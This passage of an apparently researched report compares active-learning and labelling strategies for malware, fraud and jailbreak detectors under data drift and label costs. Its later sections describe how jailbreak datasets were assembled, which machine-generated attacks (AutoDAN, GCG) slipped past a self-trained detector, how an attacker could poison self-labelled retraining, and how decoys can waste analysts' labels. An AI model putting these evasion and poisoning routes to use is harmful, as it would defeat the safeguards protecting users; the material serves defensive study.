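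The oracle labels 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of each batch. On Android, 1% is about 138 apps, and a random draw of that size would include 14 malicious ones on average. On Windows, 1% is roughly 600 files if the collection is spread evenly over two years, and a random draw would include about 300 malicious ones. The detector adds the new labels to all its earlier training data, whereas Sethi and Kantardzic's system retrained on the new labels alone.

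Three of the rules (entropy, least confident and margin) are forms of uncertainty sampling. CoreSet picks samples as far as possible from those already picked. CLUE groups similar samples and favours the uncertain ones, and BADGE looks for samples that would each change the model a lot and in different ways. EAP estimates how much each possible label would improve the model's ranking, which requires so much retraining that the researchers could not run it on Windows.

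The tables give average f-measures at the threshold where the detector wrongly flags 1% of legitimate files. On Android, Minnei and colleagues tested a linear classifier and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

| Android apps, 10% malicious | Linear, 1% labelled | Linear, 10% labelled | Forest, 1% labelled | Forest, 10% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.781 | 0.781 |
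| Random labelling | 0.785 | 0.816 | 0.780 | 0.814 |
| BADGE | 0.829 | 0.863 | 0.801 | 0.844 |
| CLUE | 0.826 | 0.856 | 0.808 | 0.845 |
| EAP | 0.824 | 0.860 | 0.792 | 0.839 |
| CoreSet | 0.799 | 0.832 | 0.760 | 0.818 |
| Entropy | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.784 | 0.836 |
| Least confident | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.785 | 0.837 |
| Margin | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.763 | 0.836 |
| Every app labelled | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.861 | 0.861 |

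On Windows, they used only the forest.

| Windows files, about 50% malicious | 1% labelled | 2% labelled | 5% labelled | 10% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Random labelling | 0.767 | 0.814 | 0.831 | 0.865 |
| BADGE | 0.783 | 0.819 | 0.865 | 0.903 |
| CLUE | 0.713 | 0.768 | 0.831 | 0.876 |
| CoreSet | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.741 | 0.821 |
| Entropy | 0.683 | 0.714 | 0.853 | 0.904 |
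| Least confident | 0.690 | 0.714 | 0.849 | 0.896 |
| Margin | 0.676 | 0.722 | 0.838 | 0.896 |
| Every file labelled | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.914 |

With two classes, the three uncertainty rules all rank samples by how close the model's score is to 0.5, so they should pick the same ones. Their results are identical for the linear classifier but differ by up to 0.022 for the forest, probably because of tied scores and randomness in training. Differences of about 0.02 between other rules may therefore be noise.

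By that standard, no rule clearly beat random labelling on Windows at the two smallest budgets. BADGE was ahead by 0.016 and 0.005, while uncertainty sampling was behind by 0.08 to 0.10. The starting model had been trained on a single month of files and was a poor guide to which labels would improve it. Minnei and colleagues suggest that a small chosen batch can also be unrepresentative or full of outliers. CoreSet, which selects distant samples, did worse at these budgets than never retraining. Uncertainty sampling matched random labelling at 5% and clearly beat it at 10%.

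On Android, where attacks are rarer, good selection helped from the start. With the linear classifier, BADGE scored higher with 1% of the apps labelled than random labelling did with 10%. Random labelling at 1% did no better than leaving the model unchanged. The forest gained less from selection, and at 1% uncertainty sampling did no better than random labelling. This fits the earlier calculation that selection should matter more when attacks are rare. But the two collections also differ in their features, starting data and batch sizes, so the attack rate may not be the only cause.

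The Android training apps are listed as being from 2017 to 2021 and the test apps from January 2020 to June 2022. If that isn't a misprint, the starting model was trained on apps from the first two years of the test period, which would make never retraining look better than it is.

### Where the 90% saving comes from

Minnei and colleagues say that combining selection with machine-assigned labels can cut manual labelling by up to 90% with performance comparable to full labelling. That figure comes from the 10% budget, where selection alone was enough. On Windows, entropy selection at that budget reached 0.904 without machine-assigned labels, compared with 0.914 for full labelling. On Android, the linear classifier matched full labelling, and the forest reached 0.845 compared with 0.861. *A comparative analysis of active learning strategies for Android malware detection* (Manca, Minnei and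 colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, also reports that 10% of the labels came close to full supervision with each of six selection strategies.

Machine-assigned labels are the model's own confident predictions, which the system adds to the training data as if they were true. Without any new human labels, a detector retrained on these predictions generally did worse than one that was never retrained. On Windows, the f-measure fell from 0.663 to about 0.60 when the system added predictions for 10% of each batch, and to 0.56 when it added predictions for 80%. Once the model starts to miss new malware, it labels those samples as legitimate, and retraining on them reinforces the error.

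They helped when the oracle had first labelled 1% of the Android apps or 2% of the Windows files, and the researchers conclude that the combination works best when the budget is below 2%. However, the researchers picked the best combination for each collection by its f-measure in the same test, so an operator who has to choose in advance should expect a smaller gain.

The comparison with full labelling also overstates the benefit of selection, because few operators label everything and a more realistic alternative is to label fewer files at random. On Windows, BADGE with 5% of the files labelled matched random labelling with 10%, so selection halved the number of labels needed. On Android, random labelling needed more than five times as many labels as selection for the forest and more than ten times as many for the linear classifier.

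### Fifty labels a month

A budget of 50 labels a month is closer to what a small team could manage. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) used this budget on two collections of Android apps. Malware made up 3.9% of the test apps in Drebin, which ran from July 2020 to December 2021, and 7.4% in APIGraph, which ran from July 2013 to December 2018. Fifty apps chosen at random each month would include about two malicious ones in Drebin and about four in APIGraph.

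ADAPT itself is a method for assigning machine labels. It accepts a prediction only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold τ, and it keeps separate thresholds for malicious and legitimate samples. Each month, it moves each threshold towards μ, the model's average confidence in that class:

τ_new = λ·μ + (1 − λ)·τ_old,

where λ sets how quickly the threshold moves. It then trains on these predictions together with altered copies and blends of known samples. The comparison covered XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, and HCC, a neural network designed for active learning.

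| Model and labels | Drebin, f-measure | Drebin, malware missed | APIGraph, f-measure | APIGraph, malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, random labelling | 0.625 | 47.7% | 0.792 | 24.2% |
| XGBoost, uncertainty sampling | 0.813 | 29.0% | 0.887 | 15.8% |
| HCC, uncertainty sampling | 0.685 | 40.3% | 0.867 | 17.2% |
| XGBoost, uncertainty sampling and ADAPT | 0.817 | 27.8% | 0.894 | 9.6% |

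For XGBoost, uncertainty sampling was far better than random labelling on both collections. The gain of 0.188 on Drebin is almost ten times the standard deviation across random runs, and false alarms fell too, from 0.57% of legitimate apps to 0.14%. HCC has no random-labelling run to compare with, so its results don't show whether selection helped. Adding machine labels to the XGBoost runs raised the f-measure by only 0.004 and 0.007. On APIGraph, the machine labels cut the share of missed malware by more than a third but doubled the false alarms.

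The size of these gains is doubtful because 50 chosen labels a month gave better results on both Drebin and APIGraph than labelling every app. In a separate test, Alam and colleagues retrained XGBoost every month on true labels for all the apps, and it scored 0.683 on Drebin and 0.855 on APIGraph. Selection may help by raising the share of malware in the training set. But the researchers also tuned the models separately for the 50-label test, which may have contributed to the gap over random labelling.

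The advantage of uncertainty sampling over random labelling nearly disappeared when XGBoost sorted Windows files into ten malware families and a legitimate class. With 50 labels a month, the f-measure averaged over the classes was 0.739 with uncertainty sampling and 0.731 with random labelling on BODMAS, and 0.782 against 0.780 on EMBER. The machine labels contributed more than selection did, adding 0.022 on BODMAS and 0.024 on EMBER. About half of the files in the underlying Windows collections are malicious, so random labels probably already included plenty of malware.

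### CITADEL's selection score

Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025), in *CITADEL*, combine three measures in one selection score for Android apps. M is the margin, the difference between the model's probabilities for its two most likely classes. D is the distance to the nearest labelled app in the model's internal representation. C is the model's confidence, its probability for the most likely class. The system rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1 within the pool and labels the apps with the highest

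score = (1 − M) + D + (1 − C).

With only two classes, the confidence and margin parts of CITADEL's score are equal after rescaling. If the model assigns the more likely class a probability of C, it assigns the other 1 − C, so the margin is 2C − 1. The score becomes D + 2(1 − C), where D is the distance term. In effect, CITADEL adds distance to uncertainty sampling and gives uncertainty twice the weight of distance.

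Haque and colleagues tested each part separately on three of their four collections, with 400 labels a month. Malware made up about 10% of APIGraph and of most years of MaMaDroid, and 37% of LAMDA.

| Selection rule, 400 labels a month | APIGraph | MaMaDroid | LAMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.672 | 0.262 | 0.309 |
| Random labelling | 0.799 | 0.278 | 0.361 |
| Confidence below 75% | 0.851 | 0.284 | 0.691 |
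| Margin | 0.923 | 0.427 | 0.757 |
| Distance | 0.921 | 0.431 | 0.753 |
| Combined score | 0.930 | 0.446 | 0.770 |

Margin alone gives most of the improvement, and combining it with distance adds between 0.007 and 0.019. Changing the training objective brings the full system to 0.935, 0.449 and 0.777. The low result for confidence looks odd, because ranking apps by confidence would select the same ones as ranking by margin. The 75% cut-off is a likely reason, since a rule that accepts any app below the cut-off may not pick the least certain ones first.

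Random labelling did almost as well as the confidence rule on MaMaDroid, but both were barely better than no retraining. A lack of labels probably doesn't explain the small gains. MaMaDroid has about 830 apps a month, so 400 random labels cover almost half of them and should include around 40 malicious apps.

LAMDA also complicates the idea that selection matters mainly when attacks are rare. Between 22% and 48% of its apps were malicious in each year from 2016 to 2022, so 400 random labels would have included at least 80 malicious apps in an average month. Selecting by margin still doubled the f-measure. Perhaps random labels mostly went to apps the model already classified correctly, while the malware it missed was changing fast. Poor tuning could also explain the result, because some of the other methods in the study performed very badly on LAMDA. For example, a linear classifier with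 uncertainty sampling and the same budget wrongly flagged 92% of legitimate apps.

With 50 labels a month, the full system scored 0.901 on APIGraph, 0.727 on Chen-AZ (the fourth collection, also with 10% malware) and 0.709 on LAMDA. Its APIGraph score is better than that of random labelling with 400 labels a month. The MaMaDroid result for 50 labels matches the LAMDA result without retraining in every figure, including the standard deviations, so it is probably a copying error.

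### The same method in two studies

Both studies use APIGraph, and Drebin and Chen-AZ both cover 2019–2021 and seem to come from the same source. Both studies also tested uncertainty sampling with 50 labels a month on boosted decision trees. On APIGraph, this method scored 0.887 for Alam and colleagues and 0.778 for Haque and colleagues. On the 2019–2021 apps, it scored 0.813 and 0.589.

These differences are about as large as the gains that Alam and colleagues attribute to selection. Tuning and duplicate apps are two possible causes. Alam and colleagues removed duplicates from APIGraph, which left 16,788 malicious apps, while Haque and colleagues count 32,089. If a test app has an exact copy in the training data, the detector can recognise it without having learned anything general. An operator can therefore compare selection rules within one of these studies, but differences between the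 studies mostly reflect how the researchers prepared the data and the models.

### Malware that changes and attackers who probe

Attackers modify malware both to change what it does and to avoid detection, according to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026). The first kind of change happens whether or not anyone runs a detector, while the second can involve probing detectors. *Trident* (2026) reports from earlier research that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. The resulting files may be well adapted to commercial antivirus products, but any effect on a researcher's classifier is indirect. The changes in these collections are therefore not adversarial drift, because they don't depend on the classifier being tested.

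Malware authors don't cause all of the change in the data. Legitimate apps also change as they adopt new operating system functions. EMBER's 2017 and 2018 releases used different sampling methods, so the data change abruptly between the two years. In LAMDA, the share of malware falls from 51% in 2013 to 1.6% in 2024, which probably reflects how the apps were collected as well as how common malware was.

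Minnei and colleagues measured change with a stability score based on individual features. For each feature, a statistical test shows whether high values are associated with malware, with legitimate files or with neither. The score compares the training data with the next batch:

β = share of features that keep their association − share that reverse it − share with an association in only one of the two.

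Detectors did better when β was higher, with a correlation of 0.58 on Android and 0.72 on Windows. But the score can't separate natural change from evasion, because a feature could lose its association with malware either when malware authors disguise it or when ordinary apps start using it. Calculating β also requires labels for the whole batch, so it is more useful for explaining past failures than for deciding what to label.

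Natural change in malware seems to leave traces that a careful attacker would remove. Alam and colleagues found that their models were less confident about malware than about legitimate apps, which helps uncertainty sampling find malware. New families of Windows malware were also fairly easy to recognise as malicious. Of the files from the five most common families that the model hadn't seen, it classified 9.8% as legitimate.

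Uncertainty sampling got good results on Android malware that nobody had designed to leave this model confident. Those results are consistent with expecting it to do poorly against attackers who discard samples that only narrowly get past the classifier. Alam and colleagues list samples designed to evade the detector among the problems their method doesn't address.

### Selection by disagreement in malware studies

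None of the eight rules in Minnei and colleagues' study compares the outputs of two models, nor do the rules in ADAPT and CITADEL. Their results support choosing which samples to label, at least on Android, but they don't test disagreement sampling. *DRMD* (2025) names three common approaches in malware detection, usually applied once a month: uncertainty sampling, conformal evaluation (which checks how well a sample fits its predicted class) and methods based on explanations. *Trident* adds that researchers often select samples that look unlike the training data.

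Some systems use several models. Minnei and colleagues describe MalOSDF, a Windows detector from 2024 in which a group of models labels the files it is confident about and passes the uncertain ones to a person. This is closer to query by committee than to a hidden detector, and its developers didn't test it on malware that changes over time. *ALPHA* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies PAC-Bayes theory to active learning for Android malware. The theory concerns a distribution of models and often uses the disagreement among them, so this work may come closer to selection by disagreement.

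Malware features can be divided naturally between the two models. The primary model could use features of a program's code, extracted without running it, while the hidden detector uses the program's behavior in an isolated test environment. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark of Android malware over time, includes both kinds of features and a third based on graphs. It found that the amount of change varied substantially between malware families and between kinds of features. If a family's code changes but its behavior stays much the same, the two models' predictions for it should start to differ.

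On the same benchmark, two existing methods lost much of their performance on the test data furthest in time from the training data. Raising the budget to 400 labels a month improved some results on earlier data but did not fix this loss. Researchers could use the benchmark's data to compare disagreement sampling with random labelling and uncertainty sampling at 50 labels a month. To cover targeted evasion as well, they would need to add working malware modified to get past the primary model.

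## What it costs to verify an attack

The comparisons so far have treated every label as equally hard to obtain. In practice, verification burdens an operator in four ways. Experts have to spend time on each sample. The correct label may not be known for days or weeks, which delays retraining. Some labels turn out to be wrong. Until a sample is labeled, either an attack continues to do damage or a legitimate user has to wait.

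### Cost per confirmed attack

If each label costs c and the yield is y, then n labels cost n·c and confirm n·y attacks, so

cost per confirmed attack = c / y.

Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes per page. The running example has 25 labels, so a round takes 250 minutes with either method. At an attack rate of 5%, the yield was 5% for random labelling and about 32% for disagreement sampling. Confirming one attack takes three hours and 20 minutes with random labelling and about half an hour with disagreement sampling.

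The two rounds no longer cost the same if attacks take longer to verify. An analyst may recognise a real shop at a glance, but confirming a phishing page can mean tracing where the password goes and saving evidence before the page disappears. Let c_A be the cost of verifying an attack and c_L the cost for a legitimate sample. Then

cost of a round = n · (y·c_A + (1 − y)·c_L)

cost per confirmed attack = c_A + c_L · (1 − y) / y.

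When an attack takes longer to verify than a legitimate page (c_A > c_L), a higher yield makes the round take longer but reduces the time spent per confirmed attack. The next table assumes 30 minutes for an attack and five for a legitimate page.

| 25 labels, 5% attacks | Random labelling | Disagreement sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks found | 1.25 | 7.9 |
| Minutes spent on attacks | 38 | 237 |
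| Minutes spent on legitimate pages | 119 | 86 |
| Total minutes | 156 | 323 |
| Minutes per confirmed attack | 125 | 41 |

Disagreement sampling doubles the time needed to label the round. In 156 minutes, the operator can label about 12 samples instead of 25 and finds 3.8 attacks. That is still three times as many as random labelling finds in the same time, but when both methods label 25 samples, disagreement sampling finds more than six times as many.

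In this example, counting hours instead of samples shrinks the advantage but doesn't reverse it. The order can reverse when the rule with the higher yield picks samples that are harder to judge. For example, one rule might pick close neighbours of a known attack, with a yield of 20% and three minutes per label. Another might pick pages with conflicting evidence, with a yield of 32% and 12 minutes per label. A reviewer who labels 25 samples would find five attacks with the first rule and eight with the second. In two hours, the same reviewer could label 40 pages and find eight attacks with the first rule, but only ten pages and about three attacks with the second.

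In general, the rule with the larger y/c finds more attacks per hour. In the running example, disagreement sampling could take about six times as long per label as random labelling before it found fewer attacks per hour. With the rougher estimates for real phishing pages, where 25 labels find a little over two attacks, the limit is only 1.8 times. At an attack rate of 50%, taking 2% longer per label would cancel the benefit.

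### Delay and waiting

Attacks keep arriving while the analyst works. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 pages a day and misses all 50 new attacks among them, and one analyst takes ten minutes to verify a page. Labelling 25 pages takes about half a working day, during which about 26 attacks get through. Labelling the whole pool of 500 takes more than ten working days, during which about 520 get through.

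Sethi and Kantardzic's simulation leaves out the cost of verifying attacks, which makes labelling the whole pool look better than labelling 25 samples. With a real analyst, it would probably make sense to deploy a first repair after 25 labels and keep labelling for a second one.

Some labels cost nothing if the operator can wait. A cardholder who finds a strange payment on a statement will report it, and the bank gets the label without paying an investigator. But by then the money has gone and the fraudster may have used the same method many more times, so the main reason to pay for a label is to get it sooner.

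Holding a sample until an analyst has checked it prevents the harm from an attack but inconveniences legitimate users. An app store can hold a new app for a day, but a browser can't hold a page that long. A malicious page that the filter misses therefore does its damage before an analyst sees it.

### Wrong labels

Even a careful oracle makes mistakes, and when attacks are rare, a small error rate on legitimate samples is enough to spoil the attack labels. Suppose an analyst wrongly calls 2% of legitimate samples attacks and misses 10% of attacks. The share of "attack" labels that are correct is then

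0.9·y / (0.9·y + 0.02·(1 − y)).

The share of attack labels that are correct is 95% at a yield of 32%, 70% at 5% and 8% at 0.2%. A higher yield therefore makes the attack labels more trustworthy, provided the analyst makes no more mistakes on the chosen samples than on random ones. The analyst may make more mistakes on samples where two models disagree.

Having a second analyst recheck every "attack" label adds little work when yields are low. At a yield of 5%, the first analyst calls 6.4% of samples attacks, so rechecking them adds 6.4% to the work. If the second analyst has the same error rates and makes mistakes independently, 99% of the "attack" labels they agree on are correct. However, the two analysts together discard 19% of the real attacks.

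Some apparent labeling errors are differences in how datasets define malware. For its Android collections, *DRMD* counts an app as malware if at least four antivirus products flag it. The EMBER2024 benchmark would have excluded a file with four flags as too doubtful.

### A hundred alerts a day

Banks and payment companies employ people to verify suspicious card payments. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) uses 12 million transactions from the payment company Worldline, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Investigators there can check 100 alerts a day. They ask the cardholder whether the payments were genuine, so one call can settle several transactions on the same card.

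Every day, the system trains a classifier on the labels it has, scores the new transactions and sends the riskiest ones to the investigators. Their answers join the training data for the next day. Carcillo and colleagues describe a version that averages two classifiers:

P(fraud) = w · P_delayed + (1 − w) · P_feedback.

The delayed classifier learns from transactions old enough that the company can treat their class as known. The feedback classifier learns from the investigators' recent answers, which are few but up to date. The weight w sets how much the system relies on the older data.

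Confirming a fraud saves money because the company can then block the card. If a call costs c, stopping a fraud saves v, and a fraction y of calls find a fraud, the net cost per confirmed fraud is c/y − v. With a call at €5 and a saving of €100, the calls break even at a yield of 5%. Random calls have a yield of 0.2%, so each fraud would cost €2,500 to find, and 100 random calls a day would find one fraud every five days. Carcillo and colleagues conclude that getting all labels from random calls would be too expensive for any real fraud detection system.

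When investigators call only about the riskiest transactions, they miss any new kind of fraud that the classifier scores low, and nobody discovers the mistake until a victim complains. Carcillo and colleagues therefore consider setting aside some of each day's calls for exploration, but point out that each exploratory call replaces one more likely to find fraud.

At this rate, ten calls a day about randomly chosen payments would find one fraud every 50 days. Using a hidden detector to choose the calls might find more. If it separated fraudulent from genuine payments as well as the one in the running example separated phishing pages from genuine ones, almost 7% of calls about payments on which the two models disagree would find fraud. Ten calls a day would then find about two frauds every three days. Carcillo and colleagues did not test this, and a real pair of fraud models might disagree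 more often about genuine payments.

They also describe getting legitimate labels without any checking, by picking unchecked transactions and assuming they are genuine. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, that assumption is wrong for two in 1,000 randomly chosen transactions. The same method could reduce the number of samples that need checking outside the disagreement region, where only two of the 465 samples in the running example were attacks. But if attackers often fool both models, as in the tests on withheld features, up to 17 of about 480 samples there would be attacks, and retraining on them as legitimate would teach the models to accept the attacks they had missed.

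### Starting with no labels at all

*Active learning for online training in imbalanced data streams under cold start* (Barata, Leite and colleagues, 2021) studies a fraud detector that starts with no labelled payments. The researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection, and used records from two banks, a payment processor and a merchant, with fraud rates from about 0.01% to about 1%. They allowed 1,000 reviews a day, or 2,000 for the bank with the least fraud, and selected payments in batches of 100.

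The best method tested has three stages. It first selects a random batch of payments to label. It then looks for payments unlike any already labelled, which requires no fraud labels. Once it has found at least one fraud and one genuine payment, it can train a classifier and switch to uncertainty sampling. The second stage helped most where fraud was rarest, because it shortened the wait for the first frauds. It gave no benefit at the merchant, where fraud was most common.

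Barata and colleagues repeated each test 35 times in each of five periods. Averaged over the four datasets, the three-stage method ranked just behind labelling every payment and far ahead of random labelling, with gains of up to 80% over the latter. Query by committee ranked low, and they suggest their simple choice of models may be why. The committee's four models all used the same features, so we can infer little from this result about a hidden detector with its own features.

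Performance levelled off after 3,000 to 6,000 labels on most of the data, and after just over 20,000 at the bank with the least fraud. If a review takes five minutes, 20,000 reviews would take one person about a working year. The daily budget of 1,000 would require ten analysts, whereas Worldline's 100 alerts would take one analyst about a day. A small team could not complete this process in a week, although most of the experiments did.

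In the study, active learning used between a tenth and a fiftieth of the labels available to a strong comparison model. That ratio depends on how the researchers prepared the data. To save computing time, they kept only 2.5% to 11% of the cards in three of the four datasets, so 1,000 reviews covered a much larger share of the traffic than they would at the real bank. They also simulated the analysts by revealing stored labels, so the analysts made no mistakes beyond those already in the labels. The tests do include some delay, because new payments kept arriving during the simulated reviews.

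### Paying for decisions as well as labels

An operator can also use experts to decide individual cases. A classifier that abstains gives no verdict on a doubtful sample and passes it to a person. Let p be the probability that a sample is an attack, C_R the cost of a review, C_FN the cost of a missed attack and C_FP the cost of blocking a legitimate sample. Accepting the sample costs p·C_FN on average and blocking it costs (1 − p)·C_FP. A review that always reaches the right answer is cheaper than both when

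C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP.

If a review costs €5, a missed attack €500 and a wrongly blocked sample €20, the classifier should abstain and send a sample to a human reviewer when its estimated probability of an attack is between 1% and 75%. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. If an attacker makes the classifier confident that an attack is harmless, the estimate falls below 1% and nobody reviews the sample. Uncertainty sampling misses these attacks too.

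Training a detector and setting the two thresholds between which it abstains both require labels, so they compete for expert time. In *Combining Active Learning and Learning to Reject for Anomaly Detection*, Stradiotti, Perini and Davis present SADAL, which divides a single labelling budget between the two. Before each round, SADAL compares how much past labels of each kind changed its output and uses the next batch for the kind that changed it more. It picks training samples just outside the abstention range, because a person will decide the samples inside it however good the model is there.

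Stradiotti and colleagues measured the average cost per sample, counting reviews, false alarms and missed anomalies, on 25 datasets. When false alarms and missed anomalies cost the same, being able to abstain reduced the average cost more than dividing the labels well. SADAL's average cost was about 10% lower than when the budget was split equally, 13% lower than when it was all used for training, and 50% lower than that of a detector that couldn't abstain.

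The advantage over the alternatives depended on which error was more expensive.

| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed anomaly | SADAL | Equal split | All labels for the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.343 | 0.510 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.122 | 0.166 | 0.161 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.290 | 0.297 | 0.299 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.913 | 0.910 | 0.890 |

A filter that must almost never block a legitimate site is closer to the top rows, and a bank that loses far more from a fraud than from an unnecessary phone call is closer to the bottom. In the bottom row, SADAL's detector missed too many anomalies, and no choice of thresholds could recover them. The datasets include anomalies that nobody is trying to hide, such as ice on wind turbines. SADAL also labelled up to 30% of the training and validation data, while an operator who labels 25 of 500 samples labels 5%.

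Unlike SADAL, *DRMD* continues to retrain in service on the cases it passes to people. This Android malware detector classifies each app as legitimate or malware, or rejects it for manual analysis. During training, it receives rewards for correct classifications and penalties for wrong ones, with malware counting about ten times as much as legitimate apps. It also receives a large penalty for rejecting an app it would have classified correctly, and a small reward for rejecting one it would have got wrong.

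When *DRMD* retrained on the apps it had rejected, it beat the best conventional detector given the same number of reviews in 10 of 12 settings. The average number of rejections ranged from three a month to 947, which is about a fifth of the apps that arrive in a month if that collection is spread evenly. In the setting with three, the detector had too few labels to learn enough and scored almost four points (out of 100) below the conventional one. A version with a fixed labelling budget gave steadier results. It adds uncertain apps when there are too few rejections and drops some rejections when there are too many.

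An operator needs analysts to review the samples on which its detector abstains. The same study cites estimates that Google Play receives at most 10,000 apps a day and that an average company can review 80 samples a day. A company screening 10,000 apps a day could therefore send only 0.8% of them to its analysts. If its detector abstained on 1%, the backlog would grow by 20 apps a day, and after a month a newly added app would wait more than a week for review.

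### Letting the detector label its own data

The cheapest oracle would be a machine, and jailbreak detection is a favourable case for testing one. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a language model ignore its safety training. Service providers use classifiers to catch such prompts before the model answers.

For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Jailbreaks make up 16.6% of the data, a share the researchers set themselves. They generated 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing ten a day from 76 texts on a public website, favouring texts that were popular or gaining votes, and combining each with a different harmful request. About 900 more came from an existing collection, and the harmless prompts came from real conversations with chatbots.

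Preparing the data took a lot of verification. Piet and colleagues kept only about a third of the 2,674 distinct prompts marked as jailbreaks in the existing collection. They defined a jailbreak as a text that works with any harmful request, and many of the prompts they rejected were role-play scenarios written for a single purpose.

They also searched the supposedly harmless conversations for hidden jailbreaks. They had a language model answer each prompt, flagged harmful answers automatically and read the 1,200 prompts that produced them. They found 54 jailbreaks (4.5%), or one for about every 22 prompts read. If there were no others, random reading would have taken about 365 prompts per jailbreak, so the automatic check cut the reading needed to about a sixteenth. The search also suggests that real traffic contains far fewer jailbreaks than the dataset, perhaps 0.3%, although it would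 have missed any that produced harmless answers.

The detector is a language model with three billion parameters. It starts with one month of human labels. Each week, it labels the new prompts itself and retrains on all the labels so far. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, the same as a copy retrained every week on human labels for all prompts. A copy that was never retrained caught 95.8%.

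This success depended on a good start. The next table gives the share of jailbreaks the detector catches when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts.

| Initial human labels | Retraining | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
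| One week | Every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |

With one week of initial labels, the detector's own labels were clearly worse than human ones. It is less certain that they did harm, because Piet and colleagues ran the tests in the lower three rows only once, and the result without retraining varied by about two percentage points either way in their repeated runs. Smaller models also did worse with their own labels. One with a third of the parameters caught 94.6% of attacks, compared with 99.7% when it used human labels.

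Combining self-labelling with uncertainty sampling made detection worse. When the detector retrained on only the least certain half of its data, the share of jailbreaks caught fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, and with the least certain tenth it fell to 96.8%. Uncertain samples are useful when a person can supply labels that the model can't reliably predict, but when the model labels them itself, those labels are the most likely to be wrong.

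The high share of jailbreaks also helps self-labelling. At the stricter threshold, 99.5% of the prompts that the detector flags are jailbreaks. If jailbreaks made up only 0.3% of traffic, about a quarter of the prompts flagged by the same detector would be harmless. Piet and colleagues didn't test self-labelling at such a low rate.

In the malware studies, retraining on the detector's own predictions without new human labels usually made it worse. The jailbreak detector started out far more accurate, and the attacks it faced changed slowly. Each of the 76 texts appears about 40 times on average, so a detector that recognises a text once has many chances to train on it again. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to get past it. If an attacker did find a prompt that the detector confidently accepted, self-labelling would help the attacker,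 because every retraining would add more copies of that prompt to the harmless class.

### A second monitor that tests what a prompt does

Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor for attacks unlike any in the training data. It examines only prompts that have already produced a harmful answer. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries. The monitor then attaches the suspected jailbreak to ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a language model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the text as a jailbreak.

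This needs no human labels. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers but only 81.5% of all attempts. The detector caught more of both, but the monitor did better on two kinds of machine-generated attack that were missing from the dataset.

| Attack | Caught by the self-trained detector | Caught by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
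| GCG | 14% | 79% |

These figures cover only attempts that produced harmful answers. They show that the detector would label most such attacks harmless, so self-labelling could go badly wrong if they became common.

Piet and colleagues also had the monitor relabel every prompt that the detector had classified as harmless. The combination caught 99.9% of jailbreaks with 1.1% false alarms, compared with 99.8% and 1% for the detector alone. The detector had missed about eight jailbreaks. The monitor caught three or four of them and added about 20 false alarms. If jailbreaks were 0.3% of traffic, the monitor would add roughly 400 false alarms for each additional jailbreak it caught. At two minutes per prompt, an analyst would need more than 13 hours to check them all.

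The monitor works much like a hidden detector. It uses evidence that the first model doesn't, the answers a prompt produces. An analyst who reads the prompts that the monitor flags but the detector accepts is labelling part of a disagreement region. Piet and colleagues recommend the monitor for bringing new threats to analysts' attention, but doubt that its labels are accurate enough for automatic retraining. The calculation above suggests that the monitor would be most worthwhile when a new kind of attack is spreading and the detector is missing many more than eight attacks.

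### Small sets of hand-labelled prompts

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) uses an online game to label successful attacks without expert review. Players try to talk a language model into revealing a password, and entering the correct password proves that the attack worked. The dataset contains 279,675 prompts from players who adapted their attempts to the defences they met. But every player is an attacker, so the game provides no labels for telling attacks from ordinary use. Also, few real systems contain a secret that shows so clearly when an attack has succeeded.

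The researchers still needed people to sort the attacks by technique, such as writing in another language or asking for a hint about the password. Several of the nine categories were rare, so the researchers judged that labelling random prompts would be inefficient. They began each category with a few random examples, or with prompts similar to a chosen text if random sampling found too few examples. They chose the rest by uncertainty sampling with a simple classifier. Between 100 and 200 labels per category were enough to build the classifiers that categorised the attacks.

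As the labelling went on, the prompts were often borderline, such as one that mixed English with Arabic written in Latin letters. A labeller has to decide whether such a prompt counts as "non-English". Pfister and colleagues don't report how long these decisions took, but borderline prompts probably take longer to label than average ones. When labelling times differ in this way, the best rule for choosing samples can depend on whether the budget is set in hours or in samples.

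## When attackers influence which samples are labelled

Attackers can send harmless samples as easily as harmful ones. If a selection rule always picks from the same part of the pool, anyone who can place samples there can use up the analysts' time and shape the operator's retraining data. Choosing samples at random is less exposed to this, because a planted sample has the same chance of selection as any other.

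### Decoys in the disagreement region

A decoy is a harmless sample that somebody sends so that the operator will spend a label on it. In the running example, the disagreement region holds 23 attacks and 12 legitimate samples. If k decoys join them,

yield = 23 / (35 + k).

With 300 decoys, the yield falls from 66% to about 7%, and labelling 12 samples in the region finds 0.8 attacks on average. The next table shows the result for all 25 labels when the decoys are added to the original 500 samples.

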